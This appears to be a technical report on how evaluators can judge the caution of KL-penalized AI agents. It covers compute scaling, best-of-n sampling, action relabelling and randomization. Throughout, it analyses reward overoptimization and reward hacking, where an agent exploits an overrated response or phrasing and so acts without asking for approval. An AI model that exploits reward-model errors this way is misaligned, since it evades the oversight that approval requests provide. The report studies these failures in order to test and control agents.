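The evidence on ambiguity aversion comes from Baillon and Placido (2019), *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*. They recruited 78 participants in Rotterdam and excluded eight who repeatedly chose clearly inferior options, leaving 70 for analysis. Participants bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with yellow and green balls in unknown proportions. For each bet, the researchers found the known probability of winning 30 euros that the participant considered as good as the bet.

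The experiment varied the chance of winning and kept the prize at 30 euros. One comparison added ten losing balls to an urn of ten, which halves the chance of drawing a yellow ball whatever the original mix. If people follow expected utility when the odds are known, this halves the utility at stake in every state, however much they value additional money.

Under multiplier preferences, the halved bet should be worth more than half of the original, because the agent is less pessimistic at lower stakes. In the earlier example with θ = 1, a bet on the unknown urn is worth 0.38 for a prize of 1 unit and 0.22 for a prize of half a unit. With a capped adversary, the halved bet should be worth exactly half. Baillon and Placido found that the matching probability for the halved bet was, on average, 3 percentage points below half of the original one. Their other scaling tests gave differences of 1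 to 2 points in the same direction. Relative to the size of the bet, participants became slightly less averse to ambiguity as the stakes rose.

With a 5% margin for error, 34 of the 70 participants showed this decreasing pattern, 26 showed no change and 10 became more averse, which is what multiplier preferences predict. Baillon and Placido caution that the average effects are so small that a common distortion in how people treat known probabilities could explain them. The experiment also involved only gains of up to 30 euros, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to a possible catastrophe.

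## Check what happens when the agent gets more compute

Whether more computing power makes an agent less restrained depends on what 1/β represents. If it is the utility the agent actually gives up to process each unit of information, making computation easier raises β, and the agent leaves its default more readily. If a developer set it, more compute doesn't change the optimal policy, although longer training brings the agent closer to it. If an analyst fitted it to past choices, the analyst has to estimate it again after the compute increases.

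### Drawing from the default until something passes

Ortega and colleagues describe a search procedure, *rejection sampling*, in which the information-processing cost is actual computation. The agent draws an action at random from its default π0 and accepts it with probability exp(β[U(a) − U*]), where U* is the highest available utility. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The agent draws each action with probability π0(a) and accepts it with probability proportional to exp(βU(a)), so the accepted actions follow the softmax rule exactly.

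A single draw succeeds with probability Z/exp(βU*), so the agent needs exp(βU*)/Z draws on average. The agent also raises the probability of its favourite action by this factor, which is the largest value of π(a)/π0(a). In the running example at β = 1, the agent always accepts acting alone and accepts asking 37% of the time, so it needs 2.7 draws on average and acts alone 2.7 times as often as under the default. An agent that averages 50 draws acts alone half the time, and one that averages 100 acts alone every time.

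The effect of more compute depends on what it changes. If it halves the penalty per nat, β rises from 1 to 2, and the agent acts alone 6.9% of the time. If the agent instead makes twice as many draws, it acts alone 5.3% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

A fixed penalty per draw would make the change far more abrupt. Suppose the agent maximizes utility minus a penalty of κ for the computation in each extra draw. Another draw has a 1% chance of finding an action worth 1 unit more, so it is worthwhile only if κ is below 0.01. Above that threshold, the agent takes whatever it draws first and acts alone 1% of the time, while below it the agent keeps drawing until it can act alone, so a small fall in κ could remove all of its restraint.

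The effect of extra draws also depends on how utilities are spread across the options. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options with utilities between 0 and 1 and a uniform default. The number of draws grew roughly in proportion to β, and each further increase in effort added less utility. The number of options made no difference as long as the spread of utilities stayed the same. In the running example, by contrast, the number of draws grows almost exponentially with β and then levels off at 100.

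More deliberation also takes time. Grau-Moya and Braun (2013), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, point out that the theory assumes the environment doesn't change while the agent computes. If it does change, the agent's policy suits a past environment. An agent that moves away from its default after long deliberation may therefore be acting on outdated information.

### Best-of-n sampling

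*Best-of-n sampling* is a popular way to use extra computing power with a language model. The model draws n responses from its default policy, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The method has no penalty coefficient, so n alone determines how far the system departs from the default.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n nats. Many papers treat this upper bound as an exact formula. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so rare that the n samples are unlikely to contain duplicates.

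The table applies best-of-n to the running example, in which acting alone has the higher score. The last column covers a bad kind of output that the default produces once in 1,000 responses but that scores higher than anything else.

| n | Upper bound on divergence (nats) | Acts alone | β that fits these choices | Returns the bad kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 1.4 | 0.4% |
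| 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% | 2.8 | 1.6% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.997% | 14.9 | 64% |

An analyst who fitted β at n = 4 would badly underestimate how often the agent acts alone at n = 1,024, even though the model, the default and the reward are the same.

In general, n and β are closely linked. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called best-of-Poisson, which picks the number of samples at random around a chosen average. The paper assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they are once each score is replaced by its percentile. The variant's divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the softmax policy with the same average score. When the average number of samples is large, the matching β is roughly equal to it, so doubling the samples roughly doubles β.

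By contrast, once a rejection sampler with a fixed β can make enough draws to find an acceptable action, extra computing power only helps it finish sooner. Anyone judging an agent's caution should therefore check its stopping rule. Faster hardware makes a system less cautious if it uses its whole computing budget and returns the top scorer, but not if it stops at the first response that passes a fixed test.

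### More search against a faulty score

If the score were always right, less caution would mean better choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when the score is wrong. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and best-of-n. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, which they called *overoptimization*.

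For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score over the default followed d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

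Recent experiments show how large the fall can be. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters and picked the one a reward model scored highest. They also tried a pessimistic score, which is the reward minus the prediction error of a small network. They trained this network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so it predicts badly on unusual ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

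| Questions | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Pessimistic score, best n | Pessimistic score, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the pessimistic score moved it down to 996th. A short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues call their method "caution", but it is pessimism in this report's terms, since it lowers rewards that the reward model has little basis for assigning. On the two harder sets, picking the most typical answer without using the reward model did even better, with 11.9% and 22.1% correct at n = 512. The network had seen only school mathematics problems in training.

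Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why extra samples can hurt. Their bound on the loss from best-of-n has one term that shrinks like 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other term grows like √(n·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on responses from the default. It grows with n because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by a full unit, enough to outscore everything else, and scores the rest correctly. ε² is only 0.0001, but best-of-10,000 returns an overrated response 63% of the time.

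They attribute the problem to n because a larger n helps the system find good responses but also lets it move further from the default. Their proposed method has a separate setting for restraint, based on a chi-squared penalty, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. Yu and colleagues consider that method too conservative in practice because it penalizes all unusual responses alike.

Khalaf and colleagues keep the n samples but choose among them by a softmax rule instead of always taking the top scorer, as best-of-n does. In one test, they used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the 5% with the highest scores. From about n = 50, the softmax rule earned around 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the default policy was best.

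Tuning the softened rule requires some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues argue that one calibration is enough because the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. They claim this for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the good responses are those between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the proxy score and those in the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then returns a good response 71% of the time at n = 25, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. If the good and bad responses were swapped, the agent would look safe at n = 500 and fail at n = 50,000. A judge should therefore test the agent at the sample sizes it will actually use.

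### Training for longer

A penalty in the training objective limits what further training can do. Consider an idealized form of training, known as natural gradient ascent, applied to the running example. Let x be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of acting alone. At each moment x grows at the rate 1 − x/β, the utility gap minus the pull of the penalty, so after training time t

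x(t) = β·(1 − exp(−t/β)).

Without a penalty, x is simply t. The probabilities of acting alone are then:

| Training time t | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 0.04 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 48% | 60% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 97.5% | 99.6% |

With a coefficient of 1, the agent soon settles at 2.7%, and further training changes nothing. With a coefficient of 0.04, the agent almost never asks at its optimum, but an evaluator who tests it early will find it much more restrained.

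Without a penalty, the policy at time t is exactly the softmax policy with β = t. Ortega and colleagues' account of an agent that runs out of time fits this case well, because training passes through the softmax policies in order of increasing β and stops when the computing budget runs out. Practical algorithms follow this path only roughly, but if a developer removes the penalty, the length of training still largely determines how far the policy moves from its starting point, as the coefficient did before.

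Some developers have removed the KL penalty, as in DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training language models to reason. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), supporters of this choice argue that models naturally move far from their starting point when they learn to produce long chains of reasoning.

*Scaling Up RL* still keeps the KL penalty to stabilize training, preserve the variety of the model's outputs and avoid overfitting to spurious rewards. But as training continues, the penalty can dominate the objective until the policy hardly changes. The recipe therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. With enough resets, longer training again lets the policy move further from the original model.

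*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares such resets with a falling penalty, which keeps the original reference and divides the coefficient by i in round i. If every earlier round converged, both methods have the same optimum in each round. The falling penalty did better than a fixed one, and the resets did better than both. The paper's explanation is that a new reference holds the policy near the good region found in the previous round, while a weaker penalty towards the old reference does not. Two methods with the same optimum can therefore produce different agents, so we can't judge an agent's caution from the softmax formula alone.

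Other developers keep the term for their own reasons:

- *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalytic materials, uses a penalty towards the fine-tuned model to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs".
- *GuirlVG* (2025), on training models to locate items on a screen, multiplies the coefficient by the reward as a share of its maximum, on the grounds that high-reward responses are the likeliest to cause over-optimization.
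- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.04 in its GRPO baseline. Without the penalty, errors increased during training when rewards were sparse and came only at the end.

*Target Policy Optimization* measures its penalty from the policy that generated the current batch of data. The penalty stops the model from changing too much between batches but doesn't tie the model to any fixed default, so it provides no lasting caution. A judge who reads "KL coefficient 0.04" in a report needs to check which policy the divergence is measured from.

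The placement of the penalty also matters. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual method subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the training loss. Rescaling the reward later changes the penalty only if the penalty is part of the reward.

In these recipes, several developers use the penalty to protect against a misleading reward, which is close to the adversary reading, and others use it mainly to keep training stable. None of them justifies it as a cost of computation.

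### Evidence and computing power

On the adversary reading, better evidence about the reward is a reason for less caution, and faster hardware alone is not. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much evidence justifies how much departure from the default. Let M be the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, K the permitted divergence in nats, and σ the spread of true rewards among responses. They prove that no policy can improve on the default by more than

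σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt.

The two limits have a common explanation. The best of m independent draws from a bell curve lies about σ·√(2·log m) above the average, and a policy with a budget of K nats can do about as well as picking the best of exp(K) responses. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the others. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), a larger budget gives the policy more freedom to choose than the data can inform.

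To test the predicted growth with M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. Their formula fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. The gold model again stands in for people, so the experiment can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with the proxies.

The formula allows caution to fall only slowly as compute grows. Making ten times as many comparisons justifies raising K by about 2.3 nats. If rewards are bell-shaped, the matching β in the price form is √(2K)/σ. If p is 1, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises K from 9.2 to 13.8 nats and β by only 22%.

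Ambiguity about the state of the world also fades with evidence, and more computation can have the same effect when an agent already has the evidence but hasn't had time to work through it. In the trap example, the agent with multiplier preferences at θ = 1 asks because it values acting alone at −1.31 when the odds of a trap are even. Now suppose it has enough computing power to analyze the task's files, and the analysis gives the right answer 90% of the time. After a clean result, the chance of a trap falls to 10% and the agent values acting alone at 0.28, so it goes ahead. The extra computation has justifiably made it less cautious. If the analysis were only 80% accurate, the value would be −0.40 and the agent would still ask.

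Extra compute justifies less caution only if the agent or developer uses it to learn about the reward model's possible error. Drawing more samples and scoring them with the same faulty reward model doesn't do this. Running a slower but more accurate judge on a few hundred of those samples might, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest such a judge as one source of true scores for their calibration.

The adversary reading also doesn't stop a developer who wants higher scores from halving 1/β, or raising θ in an agent with multiplier preferences, without any new evidence about how accurate the rewards are. For example, the argument that reasoning models need room to diverge concerns how such models learn, not how accurate their rewards are. A developer could make a better case for a lower coefficient by showing that an automatic answer checker makes fewer errors than a learned reward model.

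A judge can separate these two influences by running two experiments. In the first, the judge keeps the reward model and the written settings fixed and gives the agent more samples per decision or a longer training run, on tasks where more thinking can't reveal anything new about the outcome. If the agent then asks for approval less often, limited compute was part of what restrained it, whatever the developer says the penalty is for. In the second, the judge keeps compute fixed and retrains the reward model on ten times as many comparisons. A developer who sets the penalty based on the evidence should then be willing to loosen it, but by no more than about 2.3 nats.

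## Check whether relabelling the actions changes the choice

An agent's list of actions for the same situation can be coarse or fine. If the agent may delete some old files, the list can have one entry for deletion or a separate entry for each order in which it could delete them. To test whether this affects the choice, a judge can split an action into variants with identical results, or merge such variants, and then recompute the choice. The agent can still bring about the same results, so any change in its behaviour comes only from how the actions are listed.

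### Copies and the default

Suppose a safe action is worth 1, a risky action is worth 0, β = 1, and the risky action appears n times in the list of actions. If the default is uniform over the entries, the softmax rule gives the safe action a probability of e/(e + n). The other column shows a default that gives the risky action a total probability of 1/2, divided among its copies.

| Copies of the risky action | Safe action, uniform default | Safe action, divided default |
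|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 10 | 21% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 73% |

With 1,000 copies of the risky action and a uniform default, the agent almost never takes the action it rates higher, because a uniform distribution over the 1,001 entries puts 99.9% of its probability on the risky result. Lengthening the list has changed the default. Gottwald and Braun use the same equivalence in reverse, representing a default of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 over three options as a uniform distribution over six elements, in groups of one, three and two. Anyone who calls a uniform default neutral therefore also has to justify how the actions are listed.

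The divided default leaves the choice alone because of the *chain rule* for KL divergence. Write each entry as a pair (x, y), where x is the result and y is the variant. Since π(x, y) = π(x)·π(y|x), and the same holds for π0,

log[π(x, y)/π0(x, y)] = log[π(x)/π0(x)] + log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)].

Averaging under π gives

KL over entries = KL over results + Σ π(x)·KL(π(·|x)‖π0(·|x)).

The last term is the average divergence within each result, and it is never negative. If all variants of a result have the same utility, the agent gains no utility by favouring one of them, so it keeps the default's proportions within each result. The last term is then zero, and the objective is the same as for the original list. Splitting an action into exact copies can therefore change the choice only if it changes the default's total probability for some result.

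In reinforcement learning, the problem arises with entropy bonuses, which amount to a uniform default. At β = 1, an agent can receive a bonus of up to log 10 ≈ 2.3 units by spreading its choice over ten identical actions. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that randomizing over actions need not lead to varied next states. They propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead, and report that their methods for reducing redundancy work in an artificial environment with many redundant actions, on Atari games and on simulated robots.

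### Variants with different utilities

Merging is harder when the variants in a group are not equally good. The agent then favours the better ones, and the group is worth more to it than their average. Applying the formula for the softmax value inside the group gives its effective utility:

V(x) = (1/β)·log E[exp(βU)], averaged over the default within the group.

The agent chooses among groups by the softmax rule with V in place of U. Gottwald and Braun derive this recursion and conclude that an agent choosing among several decision problems should compare their values V, which account for the information processing the later decision requires, instead of their expected utilities.

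Suppose the agent that asks for approval 99% of the time by default has 100 equally likely ways of phrasing a decision to act alone. The reward model scores asking and 99 of the phrasings at 0, but mistakenly gives the last phrasing 10. The average score for acting alone is 0.1, and a judge who merged the phrasings and used that average would predict that the agent acts alone 1.1% of the time at β = 1. The effective utility of acting alone is actually log(0.99 + 0.01·exp(10)) ≈ 5.4, so the agent acts alone 69% of the time, nearly always with the overrated phrasing. The average approximates the effective utility well only when β is small. As β grows, the effective utility approaches 10, the highest score of any phrasing.

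Gottwald and Braun also allow each stage of a decision to have its own penalty coefficient. If the developer kept a coefficient of 1 for the choice between asking and acting, but raised it to 10 for the choice of phrasing, the effective utility of acting alone would fall to 0.17 and the agent would act alone 1.2% of the time. The stronger penalty would also make it harder for the agent to learn phrasings that are really better. With two coefficients, the developer's grouping of the actions affects the agent's behaviour, so anyone judging the agent's caution would need to know the grouping.

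### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists have argued about duplicate options since 1960, when Gerard Debreu reviewed Duncan Luce's book on choice. Under Luce's axiom, adding an option to a menu must not change the odds between the existing options. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. Then a second bus is added, identical except for its colour. The axiom and the ordinary logit rule both imply that the traveller now takes each of the three a third of the time, so the train's share falls from a half to a third. Debreu thought it more sensible for the train to keep its half and for the buses to share the rest. Blavatskyy (2023), who uses a car instead of a train, describes the problem as one of substitution, because the new bus replaces the old bus and not the car.

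A fixed default can produce either answer. If each bus gets the weight that the single bus had, each of the three options has a probability of one third. If the two buses share that weight, the train keeps its probability of one half. The softmax formula doesn't determine which answer is right.

Under rational inattention, the agent resolves the relabelling problem by choosing its own default. As shown earlier, the average choice probabilities P0 maximize E[λ·log Σ P0_j·exp(v_j/λ)]. If two buses have the same payoff in every state, only their combined probability affects this formula. Matějka and McKay prove that adding a known duplicate therefore doesn't change the other choice probabilities. The split between the duplicates is arbitrary, so a judge comparing two runs of such an agent should first add the duplicates' probabilities together.

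The agent must know beforehand that the options are duplicates. If it cannot tell three options apart until it studies them, ordinary logit applies, even in a state where two of them happen to be equally good.

Matějka and McKay's own bus example covers the cases in between. Each bus is fast with probability 1/2, and is worth 1 if fast and 0 if slow. The train is always worth 1/2. The speeds of the two buses have a correlation of ρ, so both are slow with probability (1 + ρ)/4. Let B be the agent's average probability of taking either bus, and let k = exp(1/(2λ)) + exp(−1/(2λ)) − 2. If the agent uses all three options, setting the derivative of the formula above to zero gives

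(1 + ρ)·(2B − 1)/(1 + kB(1 − B)) = (1 − ρ)/(1 + kB/2).

At ρ = 1 the right-hand side is zero and B is 1/2 for any λ. The table uses λ = 0.4, one of the two values Matějka and McKay plot, and adds an agent with a fixed, uniform default over the three options.

| Correlation ρ | Train is the best option | Takes the train, chosen default | Takes the train, fixed uniform default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 38% |
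| 0 | 25% | 15% | 29% |
| −0.5 | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |

At a correlation of 0, the agent with a chosen default takes the train less often than a fully informed traveller would. It processes less information by comparing the buses with each other and giving less attention to how they compare with the train. Below a correlation of about −0.31, it never takes the train, even though the train is best in up to 17% of cases. Matějka and McKay prove more generally that when the payoffs of two actions become more alike, the combined probability of choosing them falls.

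In Matějka and McKay's earlier case of a new option that increases the use of an old one, one action pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and a second always pays 1/2. If state 1 has probability 80% and λ = 0.4, the agent never takes the first action. If a third action is added that pays 3 in state 1 and −3 in state 2, the agent takes the first action in state 2, or about 20% of the time overall. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018), people faced a problem with this structure. They saw red and blue balls on a screen and chose among actions whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. Adding an option led people to choose an existing one more often.

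Actions that are duplicates in one task may differ in another, and this affects which of them an agent uses. In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, Genewein and Braun (2013) gave a simulated agent with a chosen default several tasks of colouring cells in a 3 × 3 grid. In one task, all 126 patterns with exactly four coloured cells earned the top score. Only nine of those patterns were also best in another task, and at a high β the agent used just those nine for both. This saved information because its behaviour depended less on the task. With a fixed uniform default, the agent would have spread its choice over all 126.

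### Merging states

One can relabel the states of the world as well as the actions. Suppose action a pays 1 in states 1 and 2, and action b pays 1 in state 3. States 1 and 2 are then equivalent for anyone choosing between a and b. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) calls an agent's behaviour *invariant under compression* if merging such states never changes it. In this example, the agent must choose a equally often in states 1 and 2, and moving probability between them must not change its choices.

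An agent whose information cost is mutual information has this property. By the chain rule, the information its action carries about the state equals the information it carries about the payoffs plus any further information about which of several states with the same payoffs holds. The further information adds to the cost without raising the expected payoff, so the agent acquires none. Caplin and colleagues prove a converse, which is much harder. They show that, among costs equal to the expected change in some convex function of the agent's beliefs, only mutual information makes behaviour invariant under compression.

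They regard the property as an ideal, since a well-designed machine would not spend capacity on distinctions that don't affect payoffs. It is less convincing as a description of real observers because it makes all states equally easy to tell apart. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) reviews the objection that similar outcomes should be harder to distinguish than dissimilar ones. Dean and Neligh tested this with two actions and many states, where payoffs depended only on whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold. Participants were better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, although compression invariance implies that they should do equally well.

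The rationally inattentive agent from the trap example acted alone in 15.2% of trapped tasks at a price of 1 per nat. If half the traps are obvious and half are subtle, but all do the same damage, the model predicts 15.2% for both. A real system would probably catch more of the obvious traps. A good result on a test set full of obvious traps is therefore weak evidence about subtle ones, even if the model fits that result perfectly.

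KL-regularized language models need not be invariant under compression, for a different reason: their default depends on the prompt. Two prompts may describe the same task with the same payoffs, yet the frozen model may ask for approval 99% of the time after one and 90% after the other. The trained model at β = 1 would then act alone 2.7% of the time after the first prompt and 23% after the second. Rewording the prompts in a safety test is an easy way to find such differences.

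### Tokens, answers and meanings

A language model writes its answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. One can treat each token as an action, or the whole answer as a single action. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the chain rule gives

KL over answers = Σ E_π[KL for the next token, given the text so far], summed over all positions.

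The two descriptions have the same total penalty, as long as it is averaged over text generated by the new policy. They also give the same optimal policy if the agent values each token by the effective utility of the answers that could follow it. Scoring a token by the average reward of the default's continuations would give a different policy. In the example with the overrated phrasing, the first word of a decision to act alone would score 0.1 instead of 5.4.

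Some training reports give the divergence per token, which can make a large change look small. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens. That is enough for the model to always give a kind of answer that the default gives about once in 22,000 attempts.

Averaging the divergence over tokens in the objective can weaken the penalty. Suppose every answer has ten tokens, the model decides at one of them whether to ask or act alone, and the other nine follow the default. If the developer applies a coefficient of 1 to the average divergence per token but counts the reward in full, the effective coefficient is 0.1. The agent then acts alone 99.6% of the time instead of 2.7%. If answers can vary in length, the agent can also reduce its penalty by adding routine text. Standard GRPO averages the reward term over the answer's tokens too, so when answers have equal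 length, the effective coefficient is the one the developer set. When lengths differ, each token in a longer answer has less weight in both terms.

Paraphrases are the language-model version of the two buses. A model can ask for approval in thousands of ways, and its default already spreads probability over them unevenly. The number of paraphrases matters only if it changes the total probability that the default gives to asking.

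That total may still change when a developer relabels the actions. Suppose an agent can act alone by calling a tool, and the developer adds nine copies of that tool under other names. If the default divides its 1% among the ten tools, the agent still acts alone 2.7% of the time at β = 1. If the default instead gives each copy the same odds relative to asking as the original had, the rate rises to about 21%. A judge can check for this by adding duplicate tools to the prompt and measuring how often the frozen model calls any of the ten.

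By the chain rule, the divergence over answers is the divergence over meanings plus the average divergence in wording for each meaning. The total alone is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Suppose the default asks 99% of the time. If a model asks just as often but always uses one sentence that the default would use in only one of a million requests, the divergence is about 13.7 nats. If the model instead always acts alone and keeps the default's wording, the divergence is only 4.6 nats. To estimate the change in caution, a judge can sample answers from both models, sort them by what they would lead the agent to do, and compute the divergence between the two sets of frequencies.

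### The right list on each reading

For any given list and default, the information-cost and adversary readings predict the same choices. They differ over what deserves a separate entry.

On the information-cost reading, separate entries should stand for options that the agent has to tell apart. If 1,000 risky actions differ and the agent must search through them to find the safe one, a success rate of 0.3% may fairly describe its limited search. But if the agent knows that they are copies, it has nothing to search through, and they should count as one entry in the default.

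On the adversary reading, the list of actions determines which rewards the adversary can change separately, and the default determines how heavily each change is penalized. Splitting an action into copies that share its default probability lets the adversary change each copy's reward separately. This doesn't help it against an agent that keeps the default's proportions, because the adversary's best reply is to change all the copies equally. With a uniform default, every added copy of the risky action makes it easier for the adversary to lower the safe action's score. At β = 1, the adversary subtracts 0.38 from that score when the list has one risky entry, and 0.998 when it has 1,000. The evidence for the safe action's score is the same in both cases, so nothing justifies the added distrust under the uniform default.

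Under the adversary reading, any score that could be wrong on its own needs a separate entry. A learned reward model scores text, so it may misjudge one phrasing and not another. In the earlier example, if acting alone has a single entry, the adversary can subtract at most 4.6 units from its score. If each of the 100 phrasings has its own entry, the adversary can subtract up to 9.2 units from a single phrasing, and its best reply to the softmax policy is to take 8.8 from the overrated one. The finer list comes closer to the actual error of 10 units but still doesn't cover it. If an automatic checker scores only what the agent did, not how the agent described it, all phrasings share the same error, and one entry for acting alone is enough.

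## Check what the randomness is for

An agent that faces the same kind of task a hundred times may ask for approval in some runs and act without it in others. A judge can't tell from the frequencies alone whether the agent is unsure of the facts, following a habit or mixing its actions on purpose. Better information would help an unsure agent but wouldn't change a habit, and deliberate mixing may be a protection the judge wants to keep.

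### Three sources and two offers

When learning has an information-processing cost, an agent's choices stay partly random. In the trap example, the rationally inattentive agent's choice is only imperfectly correlated with the state, and the agent would stop randomizing if it knew the state for certain.

A fixed default produces randomness even when there is nothing left to learn. The KL-penalized agent in the running example already knows which action is better and still randomizes.

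An agent may also randomize to hedge. Suppose an ambiguity-averse agent must bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition, and it tosses a coin to pick the colour. Its choice doesn't depend on the ball's colour, but the coin makes its average payoff the same whichever colour is drawn.

A judge can tell these cases apart by asking how much utility the agent would give up to have its action drawn at random, and how much it would give up to be told the best action. The table gives the maximum for each in units of utility. The hedging agent has θ = 1 and bets for a prize of 1 unit.

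| Source of randomness | Pays for a random draw | Pays to be told the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Costly learning (trap example, λ = 1) | 0 | 0.61 |
| Fixed default, facts already known (β = 1) | Depends on the reading | 0 |
| Deliberate hedge (unknown urn, θ = 1) | 0.12 | 0.62 |

The entry for the fixed default depends on whether the penalty still applies when a machine makes the draw. If the penalty is the agent's own effort in resisting a habit, using the machine removes it. The agent would then have the machine act alone every time, for a value of 1, and wouldn't need a random draw. If the penalty stands for an adversary who reacts to the policy, the adversary reacts to the machine's policy too. Always acting alone is then worth −3.6 and always asking −0.01, while a draw that acts alone 2.7% of the time is worth 0.017, which is 0.027 more than always asking. The two readings give the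 same policy in the original problem but different policies when a machine can make the draw.

A judge can make both offers to an AI agent by adding two tools to its task. One reports whether the task contains a trap, and the other picks the action at random with fixed odds. Each use of either tool reduces the reward by a set amount. The judge then retrains the agent and sees which tool it uses.

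### Hedging and the order of moves

Hedging helps only if the adversary moves without seeing the draw. With multiplier preferences, an agent that follows policy π gets one of two values, depending on what nature knows when it distorts the belief:

- Draw hidden: min_q { E_q[Σ π(a)·u(a, s)] + θ·KL(q‖p) }
- Draw seen: Σ π(a)·min_q { E_q[u(a, s)] + θ·KL(q‖p) }

If nature sees the draw, the policy's value is a weighted average of the individual actions' values, so no mixture can beat the best action. If the draw is hidden, nature must choose one belief against the whole mixture, and a belief that hurts one action may favour another.

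The ambiguity-averse agent in the earlier trap example valued each action under its own worst belief, as if the worst case could depend on which action the agent randomly drew. At θ = 1 it therefore always asked. If the worst case can't depend on the draw, acting alone with probability p yields an average of 4p in safe tasks and −2p in trapped ones. The best p is then θ·ln(2)/6, which is 11.6% at θ = 1. The agent now behaves as if two thirds of tasks contained traps, a belief under which asking and acting alone are equally good.

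At θ = 5, the agent that cannot hedge always acts alone, while the hedging agent does so only 58% of the time. Being able to hedge can therefore make an ambiguity-averse agent bolder or more careful. Hedging also protects only the average result, because an agent that draws "act alone" in a trapped task still loses 2 units.

The adversary behind the policy penalty also moves before the draw, so it sees the policy but not the action. Ortega and Lee therefore describe a stochastic policy as a guard against the environment's reactions. If the adversary could wait for the draw, action a would be worth U(a) + (1/β)·log π0(a), and the agent would take the action with the highest value. In the running example, it would always ask when β is below 4.6 and always act alone when β is above 4.6. The highest-value action is also the most probable one under the softmax rule, so the agent's best policy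 against such an adversary is to always take its most probable action, roughly as a language model does at a sampling temperature of zero.

Errors in a reward model exist before the agent samples an action, so they don't depend on which action it draws. But an attacker who reads the agent's plan or knows the random seed can use the draw to decide where to set a trap.

### Can a coin remove ambiguity?

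Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that a coin makes ambiguity aversion pointless. If someone flips a coin and bets on red for heads or black for tails, the chance of winning is one half whichever ball comes out of the urn with the unknown mix. The urn with 50 red and 50 black balls offers the same chance, so there is no reason to prefer that urn.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three problems with this argument:

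- It takes for granted that the toss removes the ambiguity. One can also evaluate the bet after the coin has landed, and then either side leaves the person betting on one colour from an unknown urn. This view makes more sense if the ball is drawn after the toss.
- In Ellsberg's experiment, the choice between urns comes with a colour already fixed, so there is nothing to randomize over.
- The person may not be able to commit. Someone who slightly prefers red may ignore a coin that picks black.

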